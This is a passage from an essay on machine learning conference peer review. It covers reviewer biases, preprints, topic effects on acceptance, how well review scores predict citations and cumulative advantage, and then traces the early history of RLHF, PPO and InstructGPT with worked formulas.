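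Reviewers also seem to give higher scores to papers that cite them. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh and colleagues compared the scores that cited and uncited reviewers gave to the same paper, which controls for differences in quality between papers. They also adjusted for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and interest in the paper.

At ICML 2020, reviewers scored papers 0.16 points higher on a six-point scale when the papers cited their work, according to an analysis of 1,031 papers. A stricter comparison of only 60 papers found a difference of 0.42 points. At EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation, the difference was 0.23 points on a five-point scale. One extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up the rankings by 11% on average, so citing a reviewer would move it up by roughly 2% to 5%. The citations weren't randomly assigned, so cited reviewers might give higher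 scores because they have more sympathy for the paper's approach.

Citation bias could slightly favor variants of popular training methods over new approaches. A paper that proposes a variant will cite the earlier work, whose authors are natural choices as reviewers. A paper that starts a new line of research has fewer potential reviewers to cite. This effect is an inference, and the study did not test it.

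A paper's conclusions may also influence how reviewers judge it. In a 1977 experiment that Stelmakh and colleagues describe, Mahoney gave reviewers versions of a manuscript with the same procedure but different results. Reviewers were significantly harsher when the results contradicted their own views. Other studies found that reviewers favor papers with statistically significant results over otherwise equal papers. Both biases would add to the difficulty negative results already face under NeurIPS's rules.

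Reviewers may influence each other too. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked medical school faculty to score grant applications, then showed them random scores presented as those of other reviewers. Forty-seven percent of participants changed their own score, all but one of them toward the scores they had seen. Stelmakh and colleagues note that grant reviewers are expected to reach a consensus, so a change of score doesn't necessarily show bias.

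A more specific worry is herding, in which the first reviewer to speak in a discussion sways the others. The organisers of ICML 2020 tested for it by randomly varying whether a supportive or a critical reviewer opened the discussion, and found no evidence that the first opinion influenced the decision. This result doesn't conflict with Teplitskiy's, because reviewers can move toward each other without the first speaker having any special influence.

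### Preprints that reviewers can see

If reviewers favor famous authors and recognise papers from their preprints, posting early should help well-known laboratories and hurt unknown ones.

Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) found roughly this pattern in about 5,000 submissions to ICLR 2019 and 2020. Among the best-known authors, papers that were on arXiv before the reviews came out were accepted more often than other papers (p = 0.02). Such papers were accepted less often among the least-known authors, though the evidence was weaker on one of the two measures of reputation (p = 0.02 and p = 0.09). Scores followed the same pattern most clearly when reviewers had little confidence in their judgment, as one would expect if unsure reviewers rely on authors' names.

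Bharadhwaj and colleagues stress that these are only correlations. Well-known authors may choose to post their strongest papers early. Tran and colleagues also found that a visible preprint was associated with a 0.67-point boost for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, but this result covers only three universities in a single year. The boost for other institutions was close to zero.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of posting a paper early on arXiv from the quality of the papers posted early. They matched 1,486 ICLR papers that were on arXiv before the review deadline with 1,486 similar papers that were not, using 18 features such as topic, length, institution rank and the authors' citations. Without correction for quality, early posting appeared to raise the chance of acceptance by about 10 percentage points. But the early papers also received about twice as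 many citations over three years as their matches, which suggests they were better.

The researchers therefore used citations to correct for quality. To estimate the effect of posting early, they calculated how much more often the early papers were accepted and subtracted how much more often they became highly cited. They made nine estimates, counting citations over one, two or three years and defining "highly cited" as the top half, quarter or tenth of papers. The effect was under 4 percentage points in seven of the nine, and in four it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

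They also found no significant difference between groups of authors. In one analysis without the correction, early posting appeared to add 2.4 points for authors at the top ten institutions and about 12 points for everyone else. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference, but they don't support the idea that preprints mainly help famous institutions.

The correction works only if posting early doesn't itself bring more citations. If it does, the subtraction removes too much and makes the effect on acceptance look too small. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption with their data. Their study is still better evidence than the raw comparison because it tries to account for quality. A visible preprint probably helps a paper's chance of acceptance a little, if at all.

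Conferences disagree about whether to restrict preprints. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, used to restrict them during an anonymity period. It dropped the rule in January 2024, on the day Elazar and colleagues learned that a conference had accepted their paper. They say they will probably never know whether their work contributed to the change.

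In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) used ICLR data from 2017 to 2025 and again found that papers on arXiv had higher acceptance rates. Papers posted there at or after submission had an acceptance rate about 6.4 percentage points higher than those posted earlier. If the main cause were reviewers seeing the authors' names, posting earlier should help at least as much. But some authors may have waited for good news before posting, so the timing is hard to interpret.

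Jung and colleagues also report that ICLR accepted 44% of papers that came with code, data or other supplementary material, and 33% of those without. Code may persuade reviewers, or careful teams may be more likely to provide it. Code also makes a method easier to use, which is another reason accepted methods might be more widely used than rejected ones.

### Differences between research topics

Reviewers of different topics may use the scoring scale differently. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, using 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. They sorted the papers into topics by title and abstract, then compared acceptance rates between topics for papers with nearly the same average score.

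Overall acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of building 3D scenes from photographs. This is partly because reviewers gave some topics lower scores, but acceptance also differed between topics at the same score. In 2026, among papers scoring close to 5, the median gap between two topics was 6.18 percentage points.

Among papers from all six years that scored close to 5, Xu and colleagues found that the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%, an eightfold difference. They warn that this is a maximum, not a typical effect. Pooling the years probably inflates the difference, because the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points between 2024 and 2026, depending on the area. A topic whose papers mostly came from 2026 would therefore have a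 high acceptance rate at a score of 5, even if ICLR had treated all topics alike within each year.

The 2026 figure avoids that problem, but some of it must be chance. If each topic had 100 papers near that score and a true acceptance rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a median gap of almost 5 points. A joint test of 146 topics also suggests a modest effect. If there were no real differences between topics, the test statistic would average 146, and the actual value was 180.4 (p = 0.028). Topic probably affects decisions at a given score, but the typical effect is likely well below 6 points.

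Xu and colleagues also caution that papers with equal scores may differ in quality. If reviewers in one field are harsher, an area chair who accepts that field's papers at lower scores is correcting for that harshness. The study shows that scores don't fully determine decisions, but it doesn't show which topics, if any, ICLR treats unfairly.

New topics did better than established ones. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics, each with at most five papers in 2023, with ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly. The table shows some of these topics.

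| | Papers in 2026 | Accepted in 2025 | Accepted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time scaling (more computation per answer) | 323 | 55.9% | 37.5% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 327 | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| LLM-as-judge (language models as graders) | 230 | 41.7% | 29.1% |
| Language model agents | 318 | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| **Average of ten emerging topics** | | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| Graph neural networks | 444 | 28.6% | 19.8% |
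| Transfer learning | 76 | 25.0% | 22.4% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 275 | 36.4% | 34.9% |
| **Average of ten established topics** | | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| **All of ICLR** | | 32.2% | 28.5% |

The acceptance gap between the two groups was 13.0 points in 2025 (from the paper's table; its text gives 16.0) and 7.9 points in 2026. In 2025 reviewers also gave clearly higher scores to papers on the emerging topics. In 2026 the median scores were nearly equal, at 4.29 and 4.22, but a gap in acceptance remained. The choice of topics may exaggerate the 2025 gap, because Xu and colleagues picked the emerging topics partly for their growth from 2025 to 2026, and researchers may have moved into topics that had just done well.

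Their tables don't give separate rates for alignment, safety or preference learning. The closest topics are LLM-as-judge and mathematical reasoning, where developers often use rewards that a program can check. Both were slightly above the ICLR average in 2026. Papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, needed the lowest score of any topic for an even chance of acceptance.

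At the other extreme, the category for societal issues and fairness, which ICLR used only in 2024, had one of the three largest disadvantages. Some safety papers may have fallen under it, though Xu and colleagues warn that the category was ambiguous. A team might therefore have better odds presenting a new preference method as a way to improve reasoning than as a way to reduce social harm.

The advantage of an emerging topic may also fade quickly. Acceptance in the ten emerging topics fell by 8.0 points between 2025 and 2026, compared with 3.7 points across ICLR. If preference learning followed the same pattern, its first papers were easier to get accepted than the many variants that followed.

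## 2014 to 2026: what happens to papers after the decision

Accepted papers receive more citations than rejected ones. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over 16 months after ICML 2023, the accepted papers that their authors ranked highest averaged 27.4 citations, compared with 12.4 for the highest-ranked rejected papers. Reviewers may have picked papers that would have done well anyway, or acceptance may have brought those papers more readers. Luck in review can affect which methods people use only if acceptance itself affects a paper's influence.

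### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for all the papers submitted that year, not just the ones reviewed by two committees. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at recognizing weak papers and poor at recognizing strong ones.

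Part of this contrast is probably a statistical artifact. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with citations. An accepted paper with a low score also tends to have something else in its favor, such as an area chair who argued for it. Even among rejected papers, a correlation of 0.22 means that scores account for only about 5% of the variation in citations (measured on a logarithmic scale).

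The 2014 reviewers also said whether each paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their review. Among accepted papers, citations had a correlation of 0.16 with the impact rating and 0.25 with confidence. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also makes a paper easier to build on.

Later conferences show the same weak relationship. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with citations per month for accepted papers that had at least one citation.

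| Papers | Number | Correlation between score and citations |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 414 | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected and traced | 680 | 0.22 |
| NeurIPS 2021, accepted | 2,285 | 0.09 |
| NeurIPS 2022, accepted | 2,553 | 0.09 |
| NeurIPS 2023, accepted | 2,963 | 0.10 |
| ICLR 2018 to 2023, accepted | 335 to 1,507 a year | 0.12 to 0.19 |

The later NeurIPS correlations are too large to be chance with so many papers, but they leave about 99% of the variation unexplained. Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic, so a low correlation doesn't show that reviewers misjudge quality.

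The average review score is a somewhat better guide to citations among rejected papers. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. If ICLR had accepted 10% more papers each year by taking the rejected papers with the highest average scores, those papers would have ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than rejected papers drawn at random.

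Wang also tested whether one reviewer's enthusiasm shows that the others have missed something. Rejected papers with one unusually strong supporter, given their average score, did no better than a random draw (a difference of −1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 1.0). This result concerns average citations, so it can't rule out that a lone supporter sometimes spots the rare paper that changes a field, such as one introducing a widely used training method.

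An earlier analysis, *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), reports that highly cited ICLR papers from 2017 to 2019 tended to have more varied scores. In Wang's larger set, however, picking the rejected papers with the most varied scores gave no clear advantage over picking at random.

### What authors know about their own papers

Authors seem to predict citations better than reviewers do. Just after the ICML 2023 deadline, Su and colleagues asked researchers with several submissions to rank their own papers by quality, and 1,342 did. Su's team then counted citations for the 1,527 papers it could match exactly.

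Papers that authors ranked first received about twice as many citations as those they ranked last, both among accepted papers (27.4 against 13.8) and among rejected ones (12.4 against 6.4). When Su and colleagues compared each author's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring accepted papers, the averages were 25.6 and 17.6 citations, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). For rejected papers, the same comparison by score gave nearly equal averages (10.0 and 9.2).

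Reviewers had trouble spotting the most successful papers. ICML had rejected 7 of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, had a final score of 5 out of 10, lower than its authors' other submissions, though at least one author had ranked it first. ICML accepted it only as a poster.

These rankings may be partly self-fulfilling, since authors could promote their favorites more. Su and colleagues found that the result held after they accounted for preprint timing and self-citation, but talks, blog posts and well-maintained code could still matter. That kind of support may be what gets people to use a training method.

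### Disruptive papers and papers that disappear

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) tried to measure how much a paper changes the direction of research. Citation counts measure attention, which a paper can attract without changing what other researchers do. Huang used the citations among 36,113 ICLR submissions to place the work each paper builds on, and the work that builds on it, in a mathematical space. A paper counts as disruptive if the later work lies far from the earlier work.

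Review scores had almost no correlation with disruptiveness (at most 0.005 in either direction). Average disruptiveness was nearly the same for accepted papers (0.760) and rejected papers (0.762).

The result is weaker evidence against reviewers than it looks, because the measure is unreliable for individual papers. When Huang ran a smaller version of the analysis with different random seeds, the rankings correlated with each other at only about 0.55, and their correlation with the main version's rankings was slightly negative. The measure also put a prize-winning paper on score-based generative models, which many later image generators built on, at only the 26th percentile. A measure this noisy would hide much of any ability reviewers have to recognize disruptive work.

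Huang also reports that 71.2% of the 24,900 papers ICLR did not accept never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. This figure is probably far too high. Wang found later citation records for 69.8% of explicitly rejected papers, and for 85.9% of those up to 2022. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, traced 70.2% of the papers ICLR rejected from 2019 to 2025. Huang's total includes withdrawn papers, which may reappear less often. Even so, Huang's own citation network contains 13,716 papers that ICLR did not accept, almost twice the 7,167 that supposedly reappeared.

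Most rejected papers become public in some form, and many soon appear at another venue. Cortes and Lawrence found that 72 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared at AAAI, another large AI conference, whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions. Another 177 were only on arXiv.

Rejection may be harder on authors from less famous institutions. Ibrahim and colleagues compared rejected borderline papers with the same scores and found that those with no author from a top-25 institution later received fewer citations. These papers also ended up at less prestigious venues than the extent of their revisions would predict.

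### Whether acceptance itself brings citations

No published study appears to isolate the effect of acceptance at a machine learning conference on a paper's later use. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) explains that a proper test would require a conference to accept some papers at random, which no conference does.

Comparisons between venues suggest that venue affects citations but can't establish it. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) matched papers at general machine learning venues with papers on similar topics from the same year at specialist language-processing venues, and found that those at general venues had about 75% more citations. The paper attributes this to the venue, and adds a comparison limited to 4,015 authors who publish at both kinds. However, an author may send stronger work to the larger conference. All the papers had also been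 accepted, so the comparison concerns which audience a paper reaches, not whether a conference accepts it.

Citations may also affect a venue's prestige. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) cites an analysis by Seglen, who concluded that highly cited papers make a venue prestigious, not the reverse.

The best evidence that venues matter comes from journals. Larivière and Gingras (2010), in *The Impact Factor's Matthew Effect*, found 4,532 pairs of identical papers published in two different journals. The copy in the higher-impact journal received about twice as many citations on average. Because the copies were identical, differences in quality can't explain the gap. But journal readers in that period had fewer preprints to rely on, and the study compared two published copies, not an accepted paper with a rejected one.

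A natural way to study the effect of conference decisions is to compare papers that barely got in with papers that barely missed. Ibrahim and colleagues collected data that would allow this, covering 10,416 ICLR papers near the acceptance threshold, of which 4,922 were accepted. But they compared groups of authors, not accepted and rejected papers.

Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. ICLR has no fixed cutoff, and within the borderline group the chance of acceptance rises from 12% to 86% as scores improve. If area chairs tend to choose the better of two papers with the same score, the accepted papers would do better later even if acceptance had no effect.

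Another approach would compare papers that happened to get harsh reviewers with papers that got generous ones. Outsiders can't do this with ICLR's data because, as Wang notes, the review platform gives reviewers a new alias for every paper, which hides who is generally harsh. The organizers could do it with their private records.

The 2014 experiment randomly chose 166 papers for review by two committees, giving them two chances at acceptance. Their acceptance rate was 39%, compared with about 23% for the other submissions. If acceptance doubled a paper's citations, the papers with two committees should have roughly 13% more citations on average, but citation counts vary too widely to detect a difference of that size reliably with only 166 papers.

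### Can readers overrule reviewers?

Preprints let readers judge a paper for themselves, and readers sometimes disagree with reviewers. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A rejected paper can therefore still become influential. But a few famous exceptions can't show that rejection does no harm, because those papers might have spread faster if accepted, and rejected papers that readers never found are missing from the examples.

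Most preprints also go through review eventually. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined 141,961 computer science papers posted to arXiv between 2008 and 2017 and found published versions of 77% (*How many preprints have actually been printed and why*). Some authors had posted their papers only after publication, so 77% isn't a success rate for new preprints.

A paper's early citations predict its later citations far better than its venue does. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, tested this on 3,710 language-processing papers from 2016. Citations in 2019 had a correlation of 0.85 with citations in 2017, but only 0.07 with appearing at the field's main conference and 0.12 with appearing in its most selective journal.

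The comparison is somewhat biased against venues because each venue variable only records whether a paper appeared there, and a yes-or-no variable can't closely track citation counts that range from zero to thousands. The venue may also have caused some of the early citations. Still, the gap is very large, and Church and colleagues found a similar pattern with other measures. Among biomedical papers from 2016, those with at least 20 citations in the following year averaged 56 citations in the fourth year, a higher average than that of any of the 50 journals they examined.

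This is evidence about prediction, not causation. Early citations may predict later ones because early readers recognize good work, or because researchers tend to read and cite what others already cite. If the second explanation is right, a lucky start would have lasting effects.

Posting early is associated with more citations too. In *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018) studied 4,392 papers from 16 leading computer science conferences. Papers that were on arXiv before acceptance had 65% more citations in the following year than papers posted later, after adjusting for the conference, the most prominent author's citation record and how long the paper had been online.

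Feldman and colleagues stress that this isn't a causal result, since authors may post their best work early. Time on arXiv had no clear effect in their model, which supports this caution, because it should matter a lot if early exposure were the main reason for the extra citations. But time on arXiv overlaps with early posting, so the model may not separate their effects well. Elazar and colleagues also found that early-posted papers had more citations, and treated the extra citations as a sign of quality. Neither study can show how much of the gap comes from quality and how much from exposure.

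Such comparisons can be misleading, as studies of social media show. The position paper *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024) compared papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts with similar papers they had not shared. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times that of the others. But the account owners choose what to share, and may be good at spotting papers that would do well anyway.

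*Controlled Experiment Finds No Detectable Citation Bump from Twitter Promotion* (2023), a randomized trial, found a much smaller effect. Branch and colleagues, life scientists with large followings, repeatedly took five papers from the same journal and month and tweeted about one chosen at random. They promoted 110 papers this way. Just after the tweets, the promoted papers had 2.6 to 3.9 times as many downloads as the others. Three years later they had 7% to 12% more citations, depending on the database, but the difference was not statistically significant.

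The trial makes it unlikely that an ordinary tweet doubles a paper's citations, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Promotion may also work better in machine learning, where a reader can try a new training method the same afternoon. The jump in downloads shows that promotion gets people to look at a paper.

### How a small lead can grow

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of recognized scientists to receive still more recognition. The same process, also known as cumulative advantage, can apply to songs, papers and methods. If people prefer what is already popular, a small early lead can grow even when the leader is no better than its rivals.

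Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this directly in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

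All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between them had to come from chance and social influence. Popular songs became more popular when visitors could see download counts, and the top song differed between worlds. One song that was about average among visitors who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere.

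Because the assignment was random, this is causal evidence that visible popularity affects choices. The experiment may overstate the effect for training methods, because a visitor loses little by downloading a mediocre song, while a developer who picks a poor method wastes computing time and so has a reason to test it first. But testing is expensive, which gives developers a reason to copy what others use.

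A simple model called a Pólya urn shows why timing matters. Suppose two equally good methods, A and B, have *a* and *b* users. Each new user picks a method with probability equal to its current share, so the next person chooses A with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A's expected share after that choice is

(*a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*)) / (*a* + *b* + 1) = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The expected share is the same as before. This holds at every step, so A's expected final share equals its share at the start.

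Now suppose that each method has one user and a conference accepts only A's paper, which brings A one extra user. A then has two of the three users, an expected final share of 2/3, and a 75% chance of ending up with the majority. The same lucky acceptance has much less effect if each method already has 20 users when the decision arrives. One extra user then gives A an expected final share of 51% (21/41) and a 56% chance of a majority.

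Review luck therefore matters most when the decision comes before adoption, but with preprints, adoption often comes first. ICML 2026 announced its decisions three months after the deadline, so people could start using a method posted at submission well before its decision. If a method spread quickly in that time, a rejection would do it little harm. An acceptance could still help a great deal if nobody had noticed the method, because it would be near the start of the urn process.

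The model assumes that acceptance brings a fixed number of users. If it brought 20 users to a method that already had 20, A's expected share would again be 2/3. A talk at a major conference could persuade that many developers at once, though most accepted papers get only a poster.

The model also leaves out quality. If each new user in it leaned even slightly toward the better method, that method's share would eventually approach 100%, whatever happened at the start. But this could take a long time, and developers may have moved on to a different kind of training by then. Luck also affects adoption in many ways besides review. Even without a conference, if each method starts with one user, A's final share in the model is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

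### The case for ending review before publication

The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021) that scientists should stop reviewing papers before publication. Authors would post their work when they thought it was ready, and other researchers would assess it afterwards. Journals could still exist, but would select from papers already public.

Heesen and Bright judge review by its consequences for knowledge. They argue that it delays results and takes up researchers' time, and that there is little evidence it reliably sorts good papers from bad ones. They go through the likely effects of abolishing it and find them positive or neutral wherever the evidence allows a judgment. They conclude that science would be at least as well off without it.

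Evidence from machine learning gives some support for ending conference review. Review scores explain little of the variation in citations, two committees disagree on about half of the accepted papers, and authors already publish without waiting for a decision. Ending review would save reviewers a lot of work without delaying any paper already on arXiv.

Darrell Rowbottom defends the existing system in *Peer Review May Not Be Such a Bad Idea* (2022), a reply to Heesen and Bright. Their argument faces a general difficulty because many possible benefits of review are hard to measure. For example, reviewers sometimes make authors add a missing comparison, and authors may check their work more carefully because they expect reviewers to read it, but nobody knows how much this improves papers. If we count such benefits as neutral until someone proves otherwise, abolishing review will look better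 than it should.

Anonymity is another possible benefit of review. Preprint readers see the authors' names, which probably sway them as they swayed reviewers in the WSDM experiment. Heesen and Bright consider the worry that abolishing review would strengthen the Matthew effect, and some evidence from ICLR fits this worry. Ibrahim and colleagues found that among accepted borderline papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution received fewer citations. Readers may favor famous institutions, or those institutions' papers may be better in ways the scores don't reflect.

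Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022) give a further argument for open assessment in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*. A large crowd of readers can judge better than a few reviewers, even if each reader is no more reliable. If each person has a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly, a majority vote among three people is right 65% of the time, and one among 25 people is right 85%.

The calculation requires that enough people judge, and that they judge independently. The music experiment casts doubt on their independence, since people who see what others chose tend to follow. Citation counts cast doubt on whether enough people judge. Half of the ICML 2023 papers that Su and colleagues tracked had about four citations or fewer after 16 months, and a citation doesn't mean that someone checked the work. A conference gives every paper in full review, including those by unknown authors, a few readers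 who have to form an opinion.

Heesen and Bright's argument is therefore strongest for methods that many people would try anyway. A preprint from a well-known laboratory will probably get more scrutiny from its users than from four reviewers. For a preprint from an unknown team, the reviewers may be the only people outside the team who read it closely.

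## 2017 to 2022: RLHF and Constitutional AI spread through laboratories and preprints

RLHF began as a way to train simulated robots and game-playing programs when nobody could write down a formula for what they should do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behavior. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and another learned to act in ways the first scored highly. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

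Christiano and colleagues, from OpenAI and DeepMind, posted a preprint in June 2017, and NeurIPS (then called NIPS) accepted the paper for that December. NIPS's reviews of the paper (2017) were mixed. One reviewer recommended acceptance and expected the paper to "get a lot of attention from the community". Another called it a trivial extension of existing methods, and the third hesitated because the contribution seemed incremental. These doubts had some basis, since Christiano and colleagues themselves describe their work as scaling up a known approach. But limited novelty did not stop the paper from becoming influential. Paper Digest's automated ranking, *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026), places it 15th among all papers from that conference.

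### From robots to language models

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., July 2017) introduced PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI later used for RLHF. Earlier algorithms could change a model so much in one update that they ruined it. PPO limits each update by "clipping", which removes the incentive for large changes.

The OpenAI team tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with its best clipping setting. The best version with a penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. On 49 Atari games, PPO usually learned faster than a more complicated algorithm called ACER, but ACER had the best final performance on 28 games and PPO on 19.

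PPO appealed to people mainly because it needed only a few extra lines of code. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular algorithms of its kind. The PPO paper seems never to have appeared at a conference.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used 5,000 human comparisons to train a language model, GPT-2, to continue stories in a chosen style. Labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time, and to text from a model trained on an automatic measure of positive sentiment 77% of the time.

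Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers favored copying because it made a summary's accuracy easy to check. The researchers and labelers agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries only 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This paper also seems to have remained a preprint, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) still cites it as one.

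A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed much of this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by training labelers carefully and answering their questions in a shared chat room. In 61% of comparisons, labelers preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users. For a model ten times larger but trained only on examples, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after the researchers adjusted for length, labelers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 65% of the time.

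Stiennon and colleagues posted *Learning to summarize with human feedback* as a preprint on 2 September 2020, and NeurIPS accepted it for that year's conference. The reviews show how uncertain that acceptance was. One reviewer wrote that the paper "essentially presents nothing 'novel'" but still valued its results. Another raised their score from 2 to 6 after reading the authors' response, and admitted to having completely underestimated the work. In the meta-review, the area chair conceded that the paper had little technical novelty but recommended acceptance for its strong results and useful dataset. If the second reviewer hadn't reconsidered, the area chair might have decided differently.

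### How RLHF works

RLHF relies on people's comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt asks how to descale a kettle, and a labeler prefers answer A, which explains how to use vinegar, to answer B, which lists kettle brands. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and developers train it by minimizing

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)),

where *x* is the prompt and A is the preferred answer. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the labeler will choose A. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

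If the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.2, the difference is 0.8. The predicted chance that the labeler prefers A is then σ(0.8) = 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 31% and the loss 1.17, so training would adjust the scores more strongly.

A reward model is only reliable for text similar to what it saw in training, so a language model that changes too much in pursuit of high scores can find answers that score well and read badly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

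*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model in training assigns to answer *y*, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

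If β = 0.2 and the model has become 10 times as likely to write answer A, the penalty is 0.2 × log 10 = 0.46, which leaves A with a reward of 0.54. If the model became 100 times as likely, the penalty would be 0.92 and the reward only 0.08. That is less than the 0.2 for answer B at its original probability, so training would start to make A less likely.

PPO uses these rewards to update the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and PPO estimates an "advantage" *Â* for each token, which measures how much better the answer turned out than expected. The expectation comes from another neural network, the value network. PPO then maximizes the average of

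min(ρ*Â*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*Â*),

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with ε = 0.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and an advantage of 0.5. Raising its probability to 12% would raise the objective from 0.5 to 0.6. At 15% the unclipped value would be 0.75, but the clipped value would still be 0.6, so going beyond 12% would not increase the objective. If the advantage were −0.5, going below 8% would not increase it either. But if an update had mistakenly raised this bad token to 15%, the objective would use the lower, unclipped value of −0.75, so PPO could still correct the error.

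Clipping limits how much the model changes in one round of updates, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts over all of training. The full method is expensive because it uses four networks (the model in training, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value network). One NeurIPS reviewer noted that training the larger summarization model took 320 GPU-days, and regretted that many researchers couldn't afford it.

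### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI next applied RLHF to the general requests that customers sent to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's answers. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

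Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT didn't improve on GPT-3 in tests of social bias.

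These figures combine the effects of the example answers and reinforcement learning. The best evidence for reinforcement learning itself is that, 73% of the time, labelers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on the example answers.

OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, on prompts from its customers. The results were similar with labelers who had taken no part in the training, and with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The labelers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, but training a reward model on comparisons from tens of thousands of prompts averages out much of this noise.

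Customers could also see the difference. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what would come next on a web page. InstructGPT explained that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which developers use its models, on 27 January 2022 and posted the preprint on 4 March. NeurIPS (2022) scheduled reviewing for that year's conference from 13 June to 11 July, so OpenAI's customers had been using the models for over four months when review began. By then outside researchers were using them too. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), from April, tested whether models could remove offensive words from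 a sentence when told to. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on this task, succeeding 35.6% of the time compared with 38.5%.

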